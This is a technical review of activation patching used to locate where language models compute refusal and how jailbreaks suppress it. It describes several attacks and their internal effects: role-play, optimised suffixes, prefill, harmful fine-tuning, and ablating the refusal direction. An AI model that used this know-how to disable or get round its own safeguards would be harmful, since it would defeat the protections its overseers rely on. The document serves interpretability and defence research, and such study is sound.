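# Activation patching for locating refusal and jailbreak vulnerabilities in language models

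## Refusal, jailbreaks and the parts of a language model

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal states of a neural network cause a particular output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the numbers it computed on the first into its run on the second, and checks whether the output changes. In early work on language models, researchers used it to study questions such as where a model recalls a fact. They now also use it to study refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request, and jailbreaks, the manipulations that get the model to comply.

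In a typical jailbreak, a model refuses a request, then answers after someone alters the prompt while still asking for the same thing. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) take one pair of prompts at a time and ask which small set of changes to the model's internal states would bring the refusal back. An answer has to identify places in the model, so this section first describes the model's parts.

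### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. It then uses the last vector in the sequence to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts these scores into probabilities, picks the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

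Nearly all chat models share a design called the transformer, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running vector the residual stream and described it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the vector at token position *i* after layer *l* is

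$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *a* is the output of the layer's attention heads and *m* the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Applying the equation repeatedly shows that the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This is why it makes sense to ask what one component contributed.

An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position. A site is the place where a researcher intervenes, specified by its layer, token position and component.

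An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, mixes their content according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at that position. An MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, so any information about the user's words at the final position must have come through attention heads.

Software wraps the user's text in a chat template before a chat model receives it. The template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The model's activations at these tokens can carry information about the whole request because the tokens come after it. The tokens are also identical in every prompt, so an experimenter can compare activations at these positions even when two prompts differ in length.

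There is evidence that refusal relies on the chat template's tokens. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, patched activations from harmless prompts into runs on harmful ones, using several Gemma, Llama and Mistral models. The probability of compliance rose more when they patched the template tokens than when they patched the user's instruction. In a related experiment, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reinserted the tokens that open the assistant's turn into a partly generated answer. Activations at the reinserted tokens separated harmful from harmless content far better than activations at the latest generated token did.

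### How models learn to refuse

After pretraining, a model has learned to continue text, and it will often continue a harmful request with a harmful answer. It learns to refuse in a later stage of training, for which *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, some of them refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns to give answers that score well on a reward built from human judgements. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. All three methods specify how the model should behave, but not where in the network refusal should happen.

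In an influential paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training often takes a shortcut by changing mostly the first few tokens of an answer. They compared safety-trained models with their base versions, which had no safety training, and found that the predictions differed mostly over those tokens. They also forced base models to begin with an apology and a refusal, and the share of harmful answers from the Llama-2-7B base model fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. They suggest the shortcut arises because people writing training examples do not start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway, so the model gets little practice at recovering from a bad start.

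More recent work suggests that the shortcut does not fully explain refusal, because the training method also matters. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used plain imitation, imitation with written reasoning, and preference optimisation to train three base models to refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B, the component with the largest effect on refusal was an attention head after plain imitation and a late MLP layer after training with reasoning. A location found in one model may therefore not matter for refusal in another model, or in the same model trained differently.

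### Four kinds of failure

In the most familiar kind of attack, the user rewrites the prompt to hide the request in a role-play, a translation or an encoding, or spreads it over several turns. Another kind appends an optimised suffix, a string found by automated search that is often meaningless to a reader. According to Qi and colleagues, attackers usually search for a suffix that makes a compliant opening to the response more probable. Both kinds change the prompt's tokens, so activations may differ from the first altered token onwards.

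A prefill attack leaves the prompt unchanged and forces the first words of the answer. Because attention never uses later positions, the activations over the prompt are the same with or without the attack, and only those over the answer can differ.

The remaining kind changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that define its computation. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six update steps. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on benign data weakened refusal, so this can happen without harmful intent. The original and fine-tuned models may receive the same prompt, but their computation differs everywhere, so comparing activations means comparing two models.

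### Directions and projections

An activation in a large model has thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to a recognisable concept. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors of length 1, and measure how far an activation extends along them. The refusal direction, for instance, is the difference between a model's average activation on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones, scaled to length 1 when only its orientation matters.

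A two-dimensional example is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the direction be r = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a refused prompt gives the activation x = (5, 5).

- The coordinate of x along r is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7.
- The projection of x onto r is 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6).
- The remainder is (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which lies at right angles to r.

Subtracting the projection of an activation x onto r removes the activation's entire component along r. The result is x − r(rᵀx), where rᵀx is the coordinate of x along r.

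Now suppose the attacked version of the prompt gives (3.6, −0.2). The attack has lowered the coordinate along r from 7 to 2. But it has also changed the remainder, from (0.8, −0.6) to (2.4, −1.8), and someone who measures only along r will miss that. Either change might have made the model comply.

A subspace extends the idea to several directions and contains every vector one can build by scaling and adding them. Two directions that do not lie on the same line span a plane. If the directions are at right angles, a vector's projection onto the subspace is the sum of its projections onto each direction. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a subspace of one or five dimensions is very small.

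### Reading an activation and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations, such as whether a request is harmful. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use that information, as Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) stressed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses. To test a hypothesis, a researcher has to intervene by changing the activation, letting the model carry on computing, and checking whether the output changes.

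A direction can separate harmful from benign prompts at a layer where deleting it barely affects refusal. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts spoken requests. At all four layers they tested, a single direction separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, with a score of at least 0.997, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They then deleted the direction at one layer at a time and measured the refusal margin, which compares the model's scores for first words typical of refusal with its scores for first words typical of compliance. Deleting the direction at layer 16 lowered the average margin by 7.10, from 6.85 to just below zero, compared with a drop of 0.10 at layer 8.

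Part of the larger number reflects wording, because the benign prompts came from templates and the harmful ones did not. With naturally worded benign prompts, the effect at layer 16 shrank to 1.79, while layer 8 still showed almost none (0.03). The small effect at layer 8 does not prove that the early layers are irrelevant. Deleting the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01. Later layers may compensate when only one direction is deleted, or the drop may come from layer 15, which has a large effect of its own. This test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

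Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B. They split activations into sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that are learned without labels and often match a recognisable concept. Deleting features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% when they deleted an equal number that mattered only to the probe.

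### Activation patching and its origins

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model, the recipient, with activations from another run, the donor. For a jailbreak, the natural pair is a clean run, in which the model refuses a harmful request, and an attacked run, in which it answers the same request under a jailbreak. If copying activations from the clean run into the attacked run brings back the refusal, the result is called restoration. A researcher may copy the whole vector at a site or only its projection onto a chosen subspace. Steering, a related method, adds a fixed vector and needs no donor run for the particular prompt.

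Activation patching comes from the statistical method of causal mediation analysis, which Judea Pearl set out in 2001 as a way to measure how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable. Jesse Vig and colleagues applied it to language models in 2020. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it to trace factual recall and called the procedure causal tracing.

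They ran the model three times. On the first run it completed a sentence about the Space Needle with the right city. On the second they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which tended to spoil the answer. On the third they kept the noise but put back one activation from the first run. The indirect effect of that activation is

$$\text{IE} = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise})$$

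Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Studies of refusal use the same approach but replace the noise with a jailbreak.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People draw conclusions of very different strength from results like these. Much of the confusion about whether a jailbreak vulnerability "sits in" a small subspace comes from failing to distinguish the following three claims.

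The best-supported claim is that refusal can be controlled through a small subspace. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) turned refusal off in 13 open chat models by deleting one direction and on by adding it. But the degree of control varies. Foo and Lee's deletions moved the refusal margin by similar amounts in four audio models, but turned 75% of one model's refusals into harmful answers and none of another's. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a model may also represent refusal in ways other than the direction that steers it.

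**The claim that an attack works by changing that subspace** requires evidence from the attacked run. Showing that the subspace controls refusal is not enough, because an attack could reduce refusal in another way. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested the prefill attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. At the last token of the prompt, a probe gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the harmful requests that the model answered and 0.055 to harmless requests. The attack could not have lowered the score at that token, since it changes nothing in the prompt. It may still change activations within the answer, so the claim has to include the token positions it covers.

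Restoring one refusal in one run does not show that changing that subspace would repair the model, since a repair is a lasting change meant to stop a particular failure. The change could also make the model refuse harmless requests. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction, models refused even a question about the health benefits of yoga. Barez and colleagues note that finding a mechanism, even with good causal evidence, does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour, so a proposed repair needs its own test. *PatchBench* (2026) provides material for such a test by pairing prompts with harmful answers that a specific model gave. A researcher can check whether a change removes the known failure and whether it spoils the model's answers to similar prompts.

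## Choosing the two runs, the direction of the patch and the measure

An activation patching experiment needs two prompts, a decision about which run donates activations and which receives them, and a measure of the result. Each choice affects what the result can show. Two papers set out most of the method. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested several variants on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give advice from their experience with the technique. Neither paper studied refusal, so their advice needs some adapting.

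For a jailbreak, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a harmful request that the model refuses and an attacked version that it answers. Let the model write both answers in full to confirm this.
2. Choose the sites to test, such as the residual stream after each layer at the last template token.
3. Run the model on the donor prompt and store its activations at those sites.
4. Run the model on the recipient prompt. At one chosen site, replace the activation with the stored one, then let the model carry on computing.
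5. Score the output, using either the logits for the next token or a full answer.
6. Remove the patch and repeat at the next site.

The patch replaces one vector. Later layers use the new value, and attention carries its effects to later positions. Everything the model computed before the patch stays the same. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching the whole residual stream first, then single attention heads and MLPs once the rough location is clear.

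### Choosing the pair of prompts

Patching can only detect parts of the computation that differ between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching activations from an Italian translation into the run on this prompt would show where the model keeps track of the language. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" instead would show where it handles the landmark.

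The simplest pair for studying refusal is a harmful request and a harmless one with similar wording. This pair can show where the model separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026), for example, used 160 pairs of adversarial and benign prompts and measured how often a patch triggered a refusal. But if neither prompt contains a jailbreak, the experiment cannot show what a jailbreak changes. An early patch at the word that differs may also merely swap the topic, so that the model processes the other request and refuses or answers it as usual.

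A bare harmful request and its jailbroken version are a better pair for explaining an attack, because the request stays the same while the outcome changes. Kumar and Ahuja took such pairs from a collection of 10,800 attacks made with 35 methods. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the bare request and answered the jailbroken one, because the other pairs have no lost refusal to restore. This left 225 test pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and 438 for Gemma-3-27B. With this filter, the methods that work best on a model dominate its sample.

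The drawback of this pair is that a jailbreak usually changes more of the prompt than is needed to stop the model refusing. A role-play, for example, also changes the prompt's length, tone and apparent task. A patch may then restore refusal by removing all of the role-play's effects from the model's activations, without showing which part of the role-play mattered.

Comparing a failed attack with a successful one removes some of this excess, because both prompts contain attack text. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) matched 300 failed suffix attacks with successful ones on the same instructions. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens, in all layers, from the successful run into the failed one. The model then complied in most cases, so those outputs were usually enough to carry the attack's effect. This comparison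 cannot detect anything the two suffixes have in common. It also depends on what counts as a failed attack, and some of the failed attacks used random suffixes that had little chance of working.

Meng and colleagues used noise instead of a second prompt in their study of factual recall. Zhang and Nanda later found that this choice affects the results. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, and with noise the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. When they instead replaced the subject with a similar one of equal length, the peak was much weaker. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. They do not call the earlier results false, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. They recommend using real prompts where possible, and a researcher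 studying a jailbreak already has a real second prompt.

### Which run receives the patch

Putting clean states into the attacked run (denoising) tests whether a site is sufficient to restore refusal, while putting attacked states into the clean run (noising) tests whether the site's normal state is necessary for refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda, who use these terms, stress that the two directions can give different results.

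For example, suppose that attention heads A and B each add 2 points to a refusal signal in the clean run and nothing in the attacked run. The model refuses if the total exceeds a threshold. Either head is enough if the threshold is 1, but the model needs both if it is 3. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches only one head.

| Patch | Either head is enough (threshold 1) | The model needs both (threshold 3) |
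|---|---|---|
| Clean state into attacked run | Total rises from 0 to 2: refusal returns | Total rises from 0 to 2: no refusal |
| Attacked state into clean run | Total falls from 4 to 2: refusal remains | Total falls from 4 to 2: refusal disappears |

Suppose a researcher patches two heads one at a time. If either head is enough for the model to refuse, putting attacked states into the clean run will make both look unimportant, because the unpatched head still produces the refusal. Putting clean states into the attacked run will also make both look unimportant if the model needs both heads to refuse, because restoring one is not enough.

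Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as OR and AND gates. (In explaining noising for the OR case, they twice write "denoising" where the argument requires "noising".) *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis by proving that noising cannot recover complete OR gates and denoising cannot recover complete AND gates, while both find components whose contributions add up. Most automated methods for finding the parts of a model behind a behaviour use only noising, so they tend to miss redundant parts.

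Chen and colleagues therefore recommend running both directions. A component that matters only in denoising probably has a substitute, and one that matters only in noising probably needs another component to work with it. Both searches must select about the same number of components, or the comparison will put some of the additive ones in the wrong group. Chen and colleagues tested the approach on GPT-2 small with tasks such as working out who received a gift, and it is not yet known how well it carries over to refusal in larger chat models.

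If the researcher in the example records the total signal instead of whether the model refused, each patch changes the signal by 2 out of 4, in both directions and at either threshold, so the researcher can detect both heads. A continuous measure can reveal contributions that a yes-or-no measure hides, at least when those contributions add together.

A patch that leaves the output unchanged therefore doesn't show that the patched site lacks relevant information. When the model needs both heads to refuse, head A carries relevant information but cannot restore refusal alone. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, is wrong about this case when it says that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere. Patching several sites together can solve this problem, but the result then applies to the group rather than to each site. Zhang and Nanda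 found that patching neighbouring layers together typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects.

Some redundancy appears only when the experiment disrupts a head. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which then replace part of the disrupted head's effect. They cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head appeared to have less than a third of its real influence.

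A successful restoration can also mislead. An activation copied from layer 20 of the clean run includes the results of earlier layers. If refusal returns, the information needed for refusal was present at layer 20, but an earlier layer may have produced that information.

### Matching tokens when the prompts differ in length

When the bare request has 20 tokens and the jailbreak has 600, most positions in the attacked run have no obvious counterpart in the clean run.

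Patching only the template tokens, which both prompts share, avoids the problem. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this, and Arditi and colleagues took their candidate refusal directions from these positions. But this leaves the activations over the user's text unchanged, so the model can still attend to the unpatched jailbreak while it writes its answer.

Prompts of equal length can be compared at every position. They are easy to write when a harmful and a harmless request differ by one word, or when two attacks use suffixes of the same length. Few other jailbreaks can match the length and structure of the bare request.

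The donor can also be an average of activations over many prompts at a fixed position, such as the last template token. Arditi and colleagues computed such averages over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to find their refusal direction. Prompt length no longer matters, but the average loses whatever was specific to each request. An average can still help with a prefill attack, where the forced opening words have no counterpart in the clean prompt. Kwon restored refusal by placing an average from harmful prompts at the start of the answer, but an average from harmless prompts worked just as well.

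Kumar and Ahuja resampled the bare request's activations to the length of the jailbreak, repeating some if the request was too short and skipping some if it was too long. They matched the template tokens one to one. When they instead matched the user's tokens at random, the results for Llama were about as good. They suggest that most tokens in a harmful request may carry similar safety information. If so, a successful patch shows that a position in the jailbreak lacked something present in the refused request, but not that the particular word matched with it mattered.

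Software may also match tokens in a way the researcher did not intend. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score answers, cuts the donor to the recipient's length and copies it position by position. This would work badly for a bare request and the same request with a suffix. The two runs are identical up to the suffix, so copying those positions changes nothing. From there on, the template tokens that follow the bare request would line up with the first tokens of the suffix.

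### Measuring recovery

To compare patches, researchers express the result as a share of the gap between the two original runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{attacked}}{\text{clean} - \text{attacked}}$$

Each term in the formula is the score of one run. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the attacked run's score, and 1 means it restored the clean score. Recovery can also be below 0 or above 1. Zhang and Nanda use this formula with the logit difference. For refusal, this could be the logit of "I", a common first word in refusals, minus the logit of "Sure". If the clean run scores +4, the attacked run −2 and the patched run +1, recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5.

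It helps to report the original scores along with recovery, because the same recovery can leave either "I" or "Sure" more probable. At +1, "I" is already more probable than "Sure". In another pair, the scores might be +2 for the clean run, −6 for the attacked run and −2 for the patched run. Recovery is again 0.5, but "Sure" is still more probable. A recovery of 0.5 therefore does not mean that the model refuses half the time. If the clean and attacked scores are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the formula is useless.

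Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree. It is roughly linear in the residual stream, so equal contributions change it by roughly equal amounts. By contrast, they estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Probabilities also cannot fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda patched a GPT-2 head that works against the correct answer, the probability measure did not show its effect. The correct answer had an average probability of only 3% in the corrupted run, which left little room for a further drop. Similarly, if a successful jailbreak has already made refusal very improbable, a patch that suppresses refusal further will barely change its probability.

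The logit difference has a weakness of its own, which is that it can rise when a patch merely damages the model. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so very different outcomes can have the same score:

| Run | Probability of "I" | Probability of "Sure" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91% | 1.7% | about +4 |
| Attacked | 11% | 82% | about −2 |
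| Patch that restores refusal | 67% | 25% | about +1 |
| Patch that damages the model | 0.27% | 0.1% | about +1 |

Both patches have a recovery of 0.5, but the damaging one made "I" much less probable than in the attacked run. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two words separately.

KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

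$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}}) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t) \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P_{\text{patched}}(t)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and the recovery formula still works if the clean score is set to zero. The researcher does not have to choose a refusal word in advance. But KL divergence counts every difference between the distributions, including those unrelated to refusal. If the clean run opens with "I" and the patched run with "Sorry", the score will be poor even though both refuse.

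A first-token match is a simpler measure that records whether the patched run's most probable first token is the same as the clean run's. Because the result is yes or no, it can hide partial effects, as in the threshold example. Heimersheim and Nanda consider such measures better suited to confirming a result than to searching for one.

### Checking the whole answer

The measures above usually use only the first token of the answer, because generating a full answer for each site would make a search over many sites too slow. This shortcut is reasonable for many refusals. *SDialog* (2025) found that Llama-3 8B Instruct gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests, while the most probable first token after harmless ones was "Here", at 0.26.

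Measuring only the first token fails when the refused and attacked answers begin with the same word. Kumar and Ahuja found this in 10.0% of their Llama pairs and 5.5% of their Gemma-2 pairs, mostly with a few jailbreak methods. In one case the model began with a refusal and then complied, and in another "I" was the Roman numeral of a numbered list. In such pairs, a first-token match counts the attacked run as a refusal even before patching, and the KL divergence between the two runs may already be too small for patching to reduce much.

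A model can also begin by agreeing to help and then refuse, as Ben-Tov and colleagues found in some failed attacks. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a score computed from the model's logits leaned towards compliance in 92.3% of successful jailbreaks, but also in 49.7% of failed ones. A patch can change the opening of an answer without changing whether the model helps.

Once a search has found promising sites, the researcher should therefore let the model write full answers. The quickest way to score them is to look for typical refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used a list of 30 phrases to label about 215,000 responses. This method misses unusually worded refusals and counts a compliant answer as a refusal if it contains a listed phrase. Kwon checked the content of the answers without a refusal phrase and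 found that 94% were coherent harmful text.

A judge, usually another language model, can instead classify the whole answer as harmful or safe. But a patch may damage the model so that it writes nonsense, which a judge will probably label safe, as if the patch had restored refusal. A phrase list will count the same nonsense as compliance. Arditi and colleagues reported separate refusal and safety scores. Doing the same in a patching experiment would reveal answers that are neither refusals nor harmful.

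Judges also disagree. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) scored the same 12 million answers from Qwen2.5-3B with two judges. One marked 4.4% as unsafe and the other 0.3%, but only 0.12% were marked unsafe by both. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with 6,642 human labels and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance. That sample was unusually hard, because it contained only answers that another classifier had marked as harmful. A judge should do better on a plain refusal. But patched runs can produce half-refusals and garbled text, so a person should read at least a sample of the answers before counting them as restored refusals.

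## Finding the layers, positions and attention heads involved

After choosing the prompts, the direction of the patch and the measure, the researcher has to decide where to patch. Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model used in many refusal studies, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads, each with a separate output at every token. Researchers usually run a sweep, repeating the same patch at one site after another. They start with the residual stream and move to smaller parts of the model where patching it has an effect.

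### From the residual stream to single heads

Patching the residual stream at every combination of layer and position gives a grid of recovery scores, some of which are predictable. Suppose the researcher copies states from the clean run into the attacked run at the last template token. Before the first layer, the patch changes nothing because the token, and therefore its vector, is the same in both prompts. After the final layer, the patch reproduces the clean run's next-token scores exactly because the model computes them from this vector alone. Recovery at this position must therefore go from 0 to 1 between these two points, and the sweep shows at which layers. If it rises sharply between layers 12 and 14, most of the information that decides the first word has reached the last position by layer 14.

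The next sweep patches each layer's attention output and MLP output separately. Scores are usually lower than for the residual stream because each patch replaces only one layer's contribution. An effect in an attention output suggests that information is arriving from other tokens, while an effect in an MLP output suggests processing at that position.

The researcher can then patch single heads in the layers that stood out. A head's output depends on which tokens it attends to and what it reads from them, and the researcher can patch the two separately. For a jailbreak, this can distinguish a head that has stopped attending to the harmful request from one that still attends to it but reads different information from it.

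An early exploratory experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat covered all these stages except the last. It is now mostly of historical interest, since it predates Arditi and colleagues' work on the refusal direction and involved no jailbreak. The researchers wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, all asking how to make something, such as a weapon or a pie. They copied activations from harmful runs into harmless ones and measured the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure".

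The residual stream sweep gave strong effects in three regions. Two were unsurprising, since patching early layers at the word for the object turned the request into a different one, and patching late layers at the last token copied the output. The third was at a bracket in the chat template after the request, in layers 5 to 15. When the researchers patched this token at layer 9 and generated an answer, the model refused to explain how to make a pie. It still treated the request as being about a pie, so the patch had carried over something related to harm but not the topic.

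At this token, attention outputs in layers 5 to 10 accounted for most of the effect. A sweep over single heads found six with a score above 0.005. Patching all six together produced only a partial refusal, and the researchers had to double the heads' contributions to get an explicit one. They also tried two ways of suppressing refusal of harmful requests through the same heads, but the model still refused strongly. The six heads could therefore help to trigger a refusal, but the model did not need them in order to refuse.

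### The cost of a sweep and the gradient shortcut

Each patch requires another run of the model. The table gives the number of runs for one pair of prompts in a model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads.

| What the researcher patches | 20-token prompt | 600-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, all layers and positions | 640 | 19,200 |
| Attention and MLP outputs, all layers and positions | 1,280 | 38,400 |
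| Single heads at one position | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Single heads at all positions | 20,480 | 614,400 |

A study with 100 prompt pairs needs 100 times as many runs as a study with one. A full sweep becomes impractical when patching individual neurons instead of heads. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron sites for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

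Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating the effect of each patch. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the measure changes when each number in an activation changes slightly. The estimate is

$$\text{estimated effect} = (x_{\text{donor}} - x_{\text{recipient}}) \cdot \nabla_x M$$

where *x* is the activation at a site, *M* is the measure, and the gradient comes from the recipient run. For example, if the donor and recipient activations differ by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.3), the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7.

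One backward pass gives the gradient at every site. Kramár and colleagues point out that a researcher therefore needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of patching each site for a prompt pair. The measure has to change smoothly, so researchers can use a logit difference but not a judge's verdict on a full answer. This shortcut therefore shares the weaknesses of measures based on the first token.

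The estimate also assumes that the measure changes in a straight line from the recipient's activation to the donor's. This is often false for attention. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the weight on one of them is a sigmoid function of a score. If the score is 6 in the recipient run and −2 in the donor run, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119. But the sigmoid is almost flat at 6, so attribution patching would estimate a fall of only 0.02, missing about 98% of the change.

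Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in Pythia-12B. They greatly reduced the number by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. They also found misses that occur when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. For example, if the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives −0.99, which reduces the estimated total to 0.01.

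Several papers have measured the overall error of attribution patching, but none has done so on refusal. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates for connections between components correlated only weakly with the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by actual patching but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

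According to Zhang and Wang, most of the error comes from the way the rest of the network responds to the patch. If δ is the difference between the two activations and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the measure, the leading error is

$$\text{error} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

This term grows with the square of the difference δ, which is a reason for caution with jailbreaks. Zhang and Wang changed one token or swapped a name, but a role-play jailbreak can change the whole prompt and may move the activations much further.

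They also propose calculating this term and adding it to the estimate. The correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. In the remaining one, the activations differed too much for the formula to work, and the correction raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting it into several small steps solved the problem. Unlike the original estimate, the correction needs extra passes for each component, so they recommend applying it only where a warning score suggests the estimate is unreliable.

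Another remedy is to patch a few components exactly and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many of the errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They patched a sample of neurons, took the median error and added it to the estimates for the neurons they had not patched. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time checking only the largest estimates.

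The simplest safeguard is still to use attribution patching as a filter and then run activation patching on the highest-ranked sites, as Kramár and colleagues recommend. This removes false positives but cannot recover sites that the filter ranked too low. To look for those, they suggest patching random groups of the remaining sites. If a group has a large effect, the filter has probably missed an important site.

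### Tracing a route between components

Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect, including its effect through later components. Path patching measures how much of that effect travels along a particular route. Kevin Wang and colleagues used it in 2022 to study how GPT-2 small identifies who received a gift.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a jailbreak changes an early head A, which then changes a later head B. The test takes two runs.

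1. Replace A's output in the attacked run with its output from the clean run. Hold the other heads at their attacked values, and record what B produces.
2. Start the attacked run again, insert only the recorded output of B, and let the rest of the model carry on.

If refusal returns, the route from A to B is enough to restore it. The researcher can also test A's direct effect on the model's output by replacing A's output and holding all later heads fixed.

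The main difficulty is the number of routes to test. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers, so testing each pair at a single position would take about a million runs. Researchers therefore tend to work backwards, first finding the heads with the largest direct effects on the output and then looking for earlier heads that influence them.

Path patching runs the model instead of estimating its response, so it avoids attribution patching's approximation error. But holding the other heads fixed excludes any effect that passes through them, and can combine activations that would never occur together in normal use. A weak result for one path therefore does not show that the head where it starts is unimportant.

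### What attacks change inside the model

The early Llama-2 experiment compared harmful requests with harmless ones, while four more recent studies examined attacked runs. Together, these four cover the path from the attack text to the first words of the answer, but they used different methods and reached different conclusions about where the important heads are.

Ben-Tov and colleagues provide the best evidence about positions. They made failed suffix attacks succeed by patching the template tokens, and they also ran the opposite test. In 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma-2-2B, they prevented the template tokens from attending to the suffix, and almost all the attacks failed. Preventing other parts of the sequence from attending to the suffix only occasionally stopped an attack. The template tokens were therefore necessary for these attacks and usually sufficient to carry their effect.

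Both tests changed all layers at once, so they provide little evidence about which layers matter. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output at the last template token in each layer. In one example, the harmful request's contribution began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15 of 26. Across 350 suffixes, those that dominated more strongly also tended to work on more requests, and this relationship was strongest in layers 18 to 21. This evidence about layers is correlational, and Ben-Tov and colleagues did not rank individual heads.

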